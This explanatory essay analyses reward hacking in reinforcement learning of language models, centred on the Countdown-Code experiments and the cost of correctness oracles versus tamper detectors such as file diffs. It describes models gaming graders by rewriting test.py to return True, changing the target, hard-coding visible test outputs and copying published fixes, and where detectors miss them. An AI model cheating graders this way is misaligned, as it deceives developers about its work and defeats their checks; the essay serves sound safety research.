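# The cost of detecting reward hacking in reinforcement learning: correctness oracles and tamper detectors

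## How a model comes to cheat the program that grades it

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. The problem is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. In language models, reward hacking occurs mostly where a program does the grading. A model that has to make a set of tests pass can write working code or find some other way to make them pass. Developers who want to stop this need a signal that separates cheating from honest success. An exact check of every answer may be slow, expensive or unavailable, while checking whether the model edited the test file costs almost nothing but reveals less.

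Many examples come from the training of commercial models. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues published reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One passage, reprinted by Rogero, proposes making a verification function always return true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. Reward hacking can do more harm than wasting computing. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable production environments. In simulated tests, the model then attacked outside computer systems, which it never did before that training.

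### Training on automatic grades

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A rollout for a maths problem consists of the written reasoning and the final answer, while one for a programming task may include hundreds of commands and edits.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score came from a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a deterministic program that checks whether the answer is correct, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The program may compare the final answer with an answer key or run unit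 tests, which call the submitted program with known inputs and check the outputs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then popularized the approach, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty graders.

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example solutions, often written by a stronger model. This teaches it the format and basic steps of the task, so that reinforcement learning has some successful rollouts to reinforce.

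*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning that follows a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. Each step takes 1,568 tasks and makes 16 rollouts of each, about 25,000 attempts in total. People cannot read that many attempts, so much of what the model learns depends on what the automatic check happens to accept.

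### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the reward the model receives during training, for example 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they do not. The true reward is 1 if the model solved the task as its designer intended and 0 otherwise. The two usually agree, but a rollout can have any of the four combinations of proxy and true reward.

| Proxy reward | True reward | What happened |
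|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Usually an honest success. A rollout that tampered with the grader but also had the right answer can land here too. |
| 1 | 0 | A reward hack: the grader paid for a task that the model did not solve. |
| 0 | 1 | Correct work that the grader rejected, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". |
| 0 | 0 | An ordinary failure, or an attempt at cheating that did not work. |

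A reward hack is a false positive by the grader. A false negative, in which the grader rejects correct work, is also harmful, but it fails to reward good behaviour rather than rewarding bad behaviour.

The definition depends only on the two rewards, not on the model's motives. A model can learn to hack a reward without any hidden agenda, given a loophole and enough training. A separate term, attempted hack, is useful for any rollout that tampers with the grader, whether or not its answer is correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists some of the known methods in programming tasks: changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a status that signals success.

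### The Countdown-Code environment

Researchers have to know both rewards to count reward hacks, and for most realistic software tasks the true one is hard to compute or calls for judgement. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both are very easy to compute. It uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once.

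The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. The first, solution.py, holds the numbers, the target and an empty variable called expr, where the model should write its expression. The second, test.py, holds the grading function. This function compares the numbers in the expression with the puzzle's list and rejects any expression containing characters other than digits, operators and brackets. It then evaluates the expression and returns True if the result matches the target.

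The model then returns both files. The loophole is that the training program runs the returned test file. The prompt does not forbid changes to the test. It even calls for edited versions of both files and states that reward depends on the test passing.

The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test file that the model handed back runs cleanly and gives True} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

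$$R_{\text{true}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if expr equals the original target and uses each original number once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Khalifa and colleagues train the model on the proxy reward plus a basic reward for correct formatting. They compute the true reward only for monitoring, so it has no influence on the model. A rollout with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$ counts as a reward hack.

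A model can cheat the program that grades it either by relaxing the problem to fit its answer or by overriding the test. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family each did one of these on the same puzzle, which asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3B stands for three billion parameters) tried several sums, got 175 from one of them, and changed the target in solution.py to 175. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left its expression empty and rewrote the function in test.py to return True for any input. The puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but neither model found it.

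### How one hack becomes a habit

A single rollout of this kind would matter little if training did not multiply it. The algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath work. Some earlier algorithms trained an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the critic, as *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, explains, and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

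$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the text of that rollout more probable in future. If it is negative, the update makes it less probable.

Khalifa and colleagues use groups of eight rollouts. If two solve the puzzle honestly, one overrides the test and five fail, then three of the eight earn the proxy reward, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The table shows the resulting advantages beside those the true reward would have given.

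| Rollouts | Proxy reward | Advantage | True reward | Advantage if training used the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest solutions | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 reward hack | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 failures | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the proxy reward reinforces the hack as strongly as the genuine solutions, even though it would count as a failure under the true reward.

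On a harder puzzle, if seven rollouts fail and the only one to pass is a hack, the mean drops to 0.125 and the hack's advantage rises to about +2.65, twice what it was before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tasks on which nearly all attempts fail (or nearly all succeed) produce larger advantages. So a hack is reinforced most strongly on the tasks that the model cannot yet do. In both rollouts on the puzzle above, the model cheated after it had tried and failed to find an answer.

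At the other extreme, once all eight rollouts in a group cheat successfully, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the group no longer moves the model. Nothing in the proxy reward will then push the model back toward doing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

### How often hacking arose

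GRPO can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it in some rollout, and whether the model does so depends on its earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with eight Qwen and Llama models of three to eight billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, two models learned to hack, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The other six got better at the game, although the loophole was available throughout.

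The researchers then added a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning for the models that had not hacked. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions for this stage. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it occasionally cheated, for instance by making the test return True. The researchers followed common practice and kept every example that passed the test, which left 15,599. Successful hacks pass the test by definition, so they remained in the data and made up about 1.2% of it, fewer than 200 examples.

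After SFT the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but reinforcement learning raised the rate within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during training, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its rollouts. Its honest performance fell at the same time, so cheating displaced a skill the model already had. In the two models that learned to hack without SFT, the true reward merely stopped rising. Removing the hacks from the examples beforehand kept the hacking rate near zero, and penalties during reinforcement learning also kept it low.

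The 1.2% did not make every model hack often. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all after the same treatment, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Gupta and Joshi count two clear cases among the six models in the same results, which is a fairer summary than *Countdown-Code*'s claim that all six learned to exploit the reward.

Some of the resistance depended on the share of hacks in the SFT data. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the data at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, and a larger share only made the rate rise sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly 45 to 52% with the higher ones. The 19% is surprising because the same model had reached about 60% with no SFT. The other 95% of the examples may have taught it to play the game, leaving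 it less need to cheat, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

### Which file the models changed

Khalifa and colleagues also examined how one model from each route cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked after SFT and reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked after reinforcement learning alone. The last four columns of the table give the share of hacking rollouts that made each kind of change. These shares can add up to more than 100% because one rollout may make several changes. Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks its most probable next word, and at 1 it samples according to its own probabilities.

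| Model | Temperature | Hacking rate | Changed test.py | Removed the check | Changed the target | Changed the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (SFT, then RL) | 0 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.97% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (SFT, then RL) | 1 | 85.0% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (RL only) | 0 | 60.7% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.0% | 6.80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (RL only) | 1 | 60.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.0% | 7.54% |

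A developer who watched only test.py would have caught almost all of the larger model's hacks and none of the smaller model's.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that SFT passes on a particular method of cheating as well as the tendency to cheat. The 7B model's tricks match o4-mini's, which supports this conclusion. However, the comparison uses only one model per route, and the two models differ in size as well as training, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to SFT.

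### From the game to real code

The cheating carried over to other tasks. The researchers gave their trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python exercises, and showed them at most three of the tests for each problem. Among the solutions that passed those visible tests, a monitoring model judged 3% to be cheating for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after the training on Countdown-Code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%.

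The method was new, however. For the two visible test cases, one function returned 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], and it returned 0 for everything else. A solution like this leaves the test file unchanged and exploits a specification gap, which is a hole in the tests' coverage that lets a wrong answer pass.

Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to give a model an editable test file during training. Khalifa and colleagues describe this setup as a pattern that others have documented in production. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies models that rewrite their own test function, warns against treating this access as typical, since a model's permission to edit the tests is generally easy to remove.

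Recent reports from model developers emphasize another cheat, looking up the answer. Many programming tasks come from bugs that the maintainers of a public project have already fixed, so the fix exists somewhere. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model filled in missing code by copying it from a leftover build directory. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes models that kept finding new ways to reach the published fix late in training, even after engineers had deleted the later project history and the links to online copies. This kind of rollout does not tamper with the tests, but it is still a reward hack because the designer wanted the model to work out the fix itself. The copied code may be entirely correct, in which case a check of correctness alone would not catch the hack.

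## Which signal each remedy needs, and when it is paid for

A developer who chooses a remedy for reward hacking also has to choose a signal, which may be needed once or throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues classify three remedies on these two points. The signal can come from a correctness oracle, which returns the true reward for a rollout. The developer treats its verdict as reliable, but a check of correctness misses a copied fix. A tamper detector only reports whether the model changed protected material, such as the tests or the problem statement. The simplest one is a file diff, which compares a file before and after the model worked on it. Checking the test file this way misses a hard-coded answer.

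The last column of the table applies the classification to the size of the Countdown-Code experiments.

| Remedy | Signal | When the check runs | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the SFT data | Correctness oracle | Once, before training | About 16,000 |
| Penalise hacks | Tamper detector, such as a file diff | On every rollout during reinforcement learning | 160,000 per run |
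| Train on the true reward | Correctness oracle | On every rollout during reinforcement learning | 160,000 per run |

Khalifa and colleagues advise developers to filter the data wherever a one-time verification is feasible, and otherwise to penalise hacks during reinforcement learning.

### The premises of the advice

The advice to filter SFT data assumes that hacking starts there. This was true for some of the Countdown-Code models, but two of the eight learned to hack without any SFT, so there was no SFT data to filter.

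*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) reports the same thing on ordinary programming problems. The researchers told Qwen3-4B the name of the function that would run the tests, and a loophole let the model replace that function by defining its own with the same name. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with no SFT stage, it was hacking in every unprotected run.

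The advice also depends on a dataset staying the same while rollouts change. Each example in a dataset needs only one verdict, however many models later train on the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rollouts at every step, and earlier verdicts don't cover them.

If an exact check is slow or expensive, a developer may be able to run it on 16,000 examples but not on every rollout of every run. A diff takes little enough compute to run on every rollout, but it can replace the exact check only if the model's hacks change the protected files. In the Countdown game they nearly always do, because a wrong answer almost never passes unless the model has changed the test, the numbers or the target. A diff misses answers that exploit a gap in the specification, because they leave every file intact.

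This reasoning does not require the filter to use an oracle. The cheats that Khalifa and colleagues describe in o4-mini's examples changed the test, so a diff of test.py would reveal them. A developer could run that check on the fixed dataset first, since it takes little compute. The classification leaves out this combination of a tamper detector and a fixed dataset.

### Counting the checks

The cost of a remedy has two parts:

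$$\text{cost} = (\text{number of checks} \times \text{price per check}) + \text{cost of wrong flags}$$

The filter needs one check per example in the dataset, or about 16,000 checks. For reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues went through 4,000 puzzles five times and drew eight rollouts per puzzle each time, for a total of 160,000 rollouts. At 32 puzzles per step, that is 625 steps.

Both numbers are upper limits. The developer discards examples that fail the visible test anyway, so the oracle only has to check the 15,599 that passed. Training checks can be reduced in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, send a rollout to the strong check only if it passed the weak one, since a failed rollout has no undeserved reward to take away. If half the rollouts pass, the 160,000 checks fall to 80,000.

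Filtering with an oracle therefore needs about a tenth as many checks as one run of training on the true reward, whatever the price of a check. How filtering compares with a penalty depends on the prices of an oracle check and a diff. In the next table, a diff costs a hundredth of a cent and the price of an oracle check varies. These prices are illustrative, and the comparison excludes wrong flags for now.

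| Price of one oracle check | Filtering, once | Penalty with a diff, per run | True reward, per run | Runs until filtering costs no more than the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | $1.60 | $16 | $16 | 1 |
| $0.01 | $160 | $16 | $1,600 | 10 |
| $1 | $16,000 | $16 | $160,000 | 1,000 |

For a single run, filtering is cheaper than a penalty only if an oracle check costs less than ten diffs. A company might be able to afford $16,000 to verify its data when $16 worth of diffs would provide the checks for a penalty. The advice to filter wherever feasible therefore needs a justification other than the price of checks, such as the damage that wrong flags do during training or the risk that a model under reinforcement learning adapts to the detector.

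Filtering becomes more economical when several runs share a dataset, because the data only has to be verified once. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on the same SFT data. Penalising hacks in all six would take 960,000 diffs, while the filter would still need only 16,000 oracle checks, so the filter is cheaper as long as an oracle check costs less than 60 diffs. This advantage disappears if the developer generates new examples with a newer teacher before each run, because each new dataset has to be verified.

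Commercial developers may combine early and late remedies. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's engineers added alignment data before reinforcement learning, removed leaked solutions from the environments, and then screened and audited throughout training. A developer who does the same needs resources both before and during training.

The figures in *Steering RL Training* allow a rough estimate of what a real online detector costs. One of its detectors was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An ordinary run took about 3 hours on four H200 processors, while a run with the probe took about 3.5 hours on five and cost about $60. Assuming the same hourly price per processor, the probe added about $19 to a run of 51,200 rollouts, or about 0.04 cents per rollout. At that rate, it would add about $60 over 160,000 rollouts. Wong, Engels and Nanda write that a better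 implementation would run faster.

Slow checks take up training time as well as money. GRPO in its basic form cannot update the model until all the rewards for a step are in, so a slow check delays training even if there are enough machines to examine every rollout at once. A filter that ran a ten-minute oracle on all rollouts in parallel would add ten minutes to each step, or about 104 hours over 625 steps. None of the Countdown-Code experiments took longer than 60 hours in total.

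### What a wrong flag costs

A wrong flag does far less harm in a dataset than in a reinforcement learning run. If a filter mistakenly removed 5% of the honest examples from the Countdown-Code data, about 770 would be lost and more than 14,000 would remain. The loss is unlikely to matter much unless it is concentrated among the hardest puzzles.

During reinforcement learning, wrongly flagging one honest solution changes what the model learns from the whole group. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight rollouts, with two honest solutions, one hack and five failures, the detector catches the hack but also flags one of the honest solutions. If every flagged rollout gets a reward of 0, that solution's advantage is −0.38 instead of the +1.73 it would get from the true reward, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. If a harder puzzle's group has only one honest solution, flagging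 it leaves all eight rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from its one success.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, raise this objection to penalties in general, and experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda support it. In those experiments, less accurate detectors were associated with worse programming performance at the end of training. One detector was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged each answer once and without reasoning because the researchers had to limit cost and time. It identified hacks during training with only about 50% accuracy, and the models trained under it learned markedly less than those trained with the probe or an exact check, a loss that comparing detectors by price per check would miss.

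Missing a hack also does harm. In reinforcement learning, the hack keeps its full reward, so GRPO reinforces it. In a dataset, it stays among the examples the model imitates, and fewer than 200 hacks were enough to start widespread cheating in two models.

### Which signal the penalty experiment used

The classification says that a penalty needs only a tamper detector. The rule that Khalifa and colleagues give for their own penalty, however, contains the true reward. With $p$ for the size of the penalty, it amounts to

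$$R_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \text{ and } R_{\text{true}} = 0 \\ R_{\text{proxy}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To apply this rule as written, the training program needs an oracle to determine whether the answer was correct. Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions running a diff during the penalty experiments. The results therefore support a penalty whose flags come from an oracle, and they support one based on a diff only to the extent that the diff would have flagged the same rollouts.

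For hacks in this game, the two signals should agree almost completely. However, the diff would flag a rollout that changes the test and also has the right answer, while the oracle would not. The breakdown of which files the models changed doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers only rollouts that the true reward had already identified as hacks. Such cases were common in the experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, where 14% of the model's answers after unprotected training were correct and also tried to replace the test function. A diff-based penalty on a model like that would punish many correct answers, which may be good or bad depending on what the developer wants to discourage.

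### The size of the penalty is a separate choice

Khalifa and colleagues associate a penalty of $p = 1$ with the oracle and smaller penalties with the tamper detector. This has some basis, because when the oracle sets the flags and $p = 1$, a hack receives the same reward as a failure, and in this environment the training reward then equals the true reward.

A diff that detects a changed target returns the same result whether the training program then subtracts 0.75 or 1. If the diff is accurate enough for the smaller penalty, it needs no improvement for the larger one. The work needed to produce a flag depends on how the program computes it, and $p$ only sets the penalty subtracted afterwards.

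Other researchers have used the full penalty without an oracle. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 software repositories and, in one comparison run, set the reward of every flagged rollout to zero. The detector had no access to the true reward. It compared the structure of protected code before and after, watched for reads of files that a solution should not need, and reran the submitted code in a clean environment. Over that run, 0.14% of rollouts were hacks, against 36.9% with no protection. This shows that $p = 1$ needs no oracle, but it does not prove that a file diff alone would be enough, because this detector does considerably more. Wong, Engels and Nanda also used a full penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, and in their runs with the probe the trained models did not hack.

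A milder penalty is reasonable when the detector is unreliable, because an honest solution flagged by mistake keeps part of its reward. However, the way GRPO computes advantages limits this benefit and can also cancel the penalty. At $p = 0.75$, a detected hack still earns 0.25. In the group with two honest solutions, this is slightly below the mean, and the hack's advantage is −0.07. In a group where the other seven rollouts fail, its advantage is +2.65, the same as with no penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes the reduction. A lone honest solution flagged by mistake also gets +2.65. At $p = 1$, both would get an advantage of zero. The size of the penalty therefore matters a good deal, but for reasons unrelated to the cost of the signal.

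Li and colleagues treat which rollouts to check and what reward a detected hack receives as independent parts of a design. They also varied the penalty while checking every passing rollout with an exact oracle. When a detected hack earned the same reward as an ordinary failure ($p = 1$), the hacking rate at the end of training was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three repetitions. When the penalty was twice as large, hacking disappeared. The classification by signal and timing would put both sets of runs in the same row, since only the penalty differed.

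### An oracle that costs almost nothing

Khalifa and colleagues describe the true reward in their environment as "exact and cheap", and computing it takes about as little effort as a diff. By the account above, it would make sense in Countdown-Code itself to train on the true reward and ignore the other remedies. The researchers withheld it from ordinary training to imitate tasks where the true reward is impractical to compute.

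This is a sound way to study whether a remedy works when its flags are right, but it doesn't measure what the flags would cost elsewhere or how accurate they would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, which uses Countdown-Code and the programming problems of Wong, Engels and Nanda. They write that the strong check is cheap in both, so limiting its use was an experimental design choice, and that they did not test an expensive or imperfect oracle.

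Some software tasks may have no correctness oracle available. Lu and colleagues point out that production repositories come only with their existing tests, which are the ones the model learns to exploit. A developer in that position cannot filter by true correctness even once unless someone first writes better tests or reads the solutions.

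## Correctness oracles and what they cost

Correctness oracles include better tests, careful reading, answer keys, reference solutions and formal proofs. A pass usually certifies something narrower than "solved as intended". A verdict takes anywhere from under a millisecond of computing to minutes of an expert's time.

### What a pass certifies

The cheapest oracle checks only the final answer. In Countdown-Code, it evaluates the expression, and any expression that passes is correct because the game's rules fully define a solution. For an ordinary maths problem, a program compares the answer with a key, which confirms the answer but not the reasoning. Such programs rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

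A developer can try to avoid those rejections by having a language model compare the answers, but this is much slower. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured 3.16 seconds per call for a judge with seven billion parameters, about 10,000 times as long as exact matching. A judge accessed through a commercial interface can be slower still. In *Silence the Judge* (2026), calls to GPT-4o took one to two minutes each under a limit of two requests per second, and grading took 58 to 63% of the training time. An LLM judge can also be less accurate than a rule-based checker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that an LLM judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, compared with 0 and 10.4% for a rule-based checker.

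A formal proof offers much stronger evidence. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program checks every step of a proof. A pass certifies that the formal statement is true, but that statement may be a wrong translation of the original problem. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one pipeline that translates answers automatically before trying to prove them. *JURY-RL* (2026) reports how long this kind of check takes during training. Early in training, a step with 128 questions took about 100 seconds when the answers were already known. Lean verification added about 200 seconds, and a judge model with 72 billion parameters added about 80. These figures are for one check per question, on the answer that most rollouts agreed on. The judge lost most of its speed advantage when it voted four times on each answer. It then took 290 seconds on MATH-500, compared with 324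 for the Lean pipeline.

For software, the usual oracle is a test suite, preferably one hidden from the model. It checks the code's behavior only on the cases it covers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, timed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. A patch is a set of code changes meant to fix a bug, and testing a correct one took an average of 50 seconds on a server with 64 processor cores. Patches written by models sometimes contain endless loops, and during one training run 29 of 49 validation tasks hit the 30-minute time limit. The limit is necessary, but it can also fail a correct patch whose tests are slow.

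Xu and colleagues trained a judge model to replace the tests. It takes less than a second per patch on two graphics processors, but its accuracy is 72.2% on a set where about half the patches are correct. It may still be useful where no tests exist, which is common. Only about 28% of the suitable code changes they collected from popular Python projects came with tests. Each task also needs a working copy of the project's software environment, which takes about seven minutes of human work to build even with a language model's help.

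For code, a reference solution, such as the fix that a project's maintainers accepted, is a poor oracle by itself. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so comparing a patch with the reference would reject valid alternatives. The reference is more useful for checking the tests. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that confirms before training that each task's reference patch passes the tests and an empty patch fails them. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours per task in one sandbox, an isolated container for running the task, or 30 to 70 sandbox-hours for 500 tasks. The empty patch passed in two SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a model could have earned the full reward on them by doing nothing. The verdict can also depend on where the tests run. Of the 500 reference patches, 15 received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox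 had no outside network access.

Expert review is the only correctness oracle that can judge the designer's intention directly, including whether a model copied a published fix. It is also the hardest to scale. At an assumed ten minutes each, reviewing 16,000 solutions would take about 2,700 hours. Reviewers also miss flaws. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), 93 Python developers checked SWE-bench Verified by hand when it was released, yet in February 2026 OpenAI reported flawed tests in 59.4% of the failed tasks.

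The next table applies the measured times to the Countdown-Code experiments, where a filter needs about 16,000 checks and a reinforcement learning run needs up to 160,000. It assumes one server or judge running continuously. The hardware differs between rows, so only large differences are informative.

| Check | Time per check | 16,000 checks | 160,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (from Khosravi and Huo) | about 0.0003 s | 5 seconds | under 1 minute |
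| 72B judge, in batches of 128 (*JURY-RL*) | about 0.6 s | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| Lean, in batches of 128 (*JURY-RL*) | about 1.6 s | 7 hours | 69 hours |
| 7B judge, one call at a time (Khosravi and Huo) | 3.16 s | 14 hours | 140 hours |
| Software tests (Xu and colleagues) | 50 s | 222 hours | 2,222 hours |

Developers handle the last row by running many sandboxes at once. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, about 26,000 per run, using separate ones for the model's work and for grading. The bill depends on whether the machines would otherwise be idle. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 252 sandboxes at a time on the spare capacity of the computer already training the model, so it needed no extra hardware.

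### Why the training record is not enough

Oracles can be expensive, and training already produces other data, such as rewards, probabilities and gradients. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method is guaranteed to find reward hacks from this data without further information about correctness.

Their setup has a fixed grader, which gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a proxy reward $R(x,y)$. The response's true reward is $c(x,y)$. They assume that the grader accepts every correct response, so $c(x,y) \le R(x,y)$. The training record contains the prompts, responses and proxy rewards up to a given time, the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything else a program can compute from them. Its only information about $c$ comes from the grader's verdicts.

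Many different versions of the truth could lie behind the same grader. Moya and colleagues call them compatible correctness assignments:

$$\mathcal{C}_R = \{c' : c'(x,y) \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } c'(x,y) \le R(x,y) \text{ for all } (x,y)\}$$

For example, suppose the prompt asks for a function that doubles a number, and the only test is that an input of 2 gives 4. Answer A returns x + x and answer B returns x × x, so both pass. A third answer, x + 1, fails and is therefore wrong under every compatible assignment. That leaves four possibilities for the two accepted answers: both are correct, only A is, only B is, or neither is.

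| Assignment | A: x + x | B: x × x |
|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | correct | correct |
| $c_1$ | correct | hack |
| $c_2$ | hack | correct |
| $c_3$ | hack | hack |

Anyone who knows what doubling means will choose $c_1$, but the grader does not contain that knowledge. The proofs are about what a program can guarantee without it.

**Detection (Proposition 4.1).** Two training runs, one in a world where $c_0$ is true and one in a world where $c_1$ is true, start from the same model and use the same random draws. Both select the same prompt and sample the same answer. The grader returns the same reward, so the model receives the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises an alarm in the world with hacks exactly when it raises one in the world without them. When the random draws are not matched, the monitor's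 detection rate still equals its false-alarm rate, and more training data from the same grader does not change this.

**Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Suppose the developer already knows that some accepted answers are hacks. This rules out $c_0$, but $c_1$ and $c_2$ both remain, and they give opposite labels to A and B. In general, setting $c_2 = R - c_1$ swaps correct answers and hacks. The records are again identical, so a deterministic monitor gives answer A the same label in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. If the monitor uses randomness, its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more, and the monitor can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip.

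**Selective control (Proposition 4.3).** A developer who cannot tell which answers are hacks also cannot rely on an adjustment to training to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers. Suppose the model currently writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and a failing answer 20%. If $c_1$ is true, the adjustment must make B less likely without making A less likely. If $c_2$ is true, it must do the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so the adjustment is also the same, and it cannot do both. Making both A and B less likely would reduce hacks in either case, but it would also reduce correct answers.

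The last result applies to some standard safeguards, including penalties for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. Moya and colleagues describe a penalty that keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers near its earlier value. If training has shifted the model toward the correct answer, this penalty pulls it back toward the hack.

They also show that a failing run can look successful. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

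The propositions rule out a guarantee that holds for every compatible assignment. As Moya and colleagues note, this does not mean that every monitor fails on every task. Any information that excludes the troublesome assignments removes the obstacle. In the example, testing an input of 3 with a known answer of 6 would be enough to accept A and reject B. Moya and colleagues get such information by auditing some of the accepted responses.

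A tamper detector adds a different kind of outside information, the premise that a rollout which rewrote the test is a hack. The file diff adds nothing to the record, because a program can compute it from the rollout. Someone has to supply the premise, which then rules out every assignment in which such rollouts count as honest successes. The detector takes little work because a person decides once what cheating looks like, whereas an oracle has to produce a new verdict for every answer. The premise helps only to the extent that it is true and relevant. In the doubling example, neither answer changes a file, so a diff rules out none of the four assignments.

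### Test suites that accept wrong patches

An oracle adds information only to the extent that its verdicts are right, and software tests often accept wrong code. Rajan measured how often this happens on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were meant to be incorrect but still pass, and Rajan applied each one in the task's container and ran the project's tests. A task counted as hackable if at least one such patch passed.

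The audit covered 50 tasks, one of which was excluded because its reference patch did not work. Single attempts succeeded on 9 of the remaining 49. Two more rounds, in which the model could read the logs of its failed attempts, added 5, for a total of 14 tasks, or 28.5%. Rajan sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, and made one attempt at each. Only 16 gave a usable result, and 4 of those were hackable, for the reported rate of 25.0%. The model calls cost $6.04 for the first audit and $8.29 for the second.

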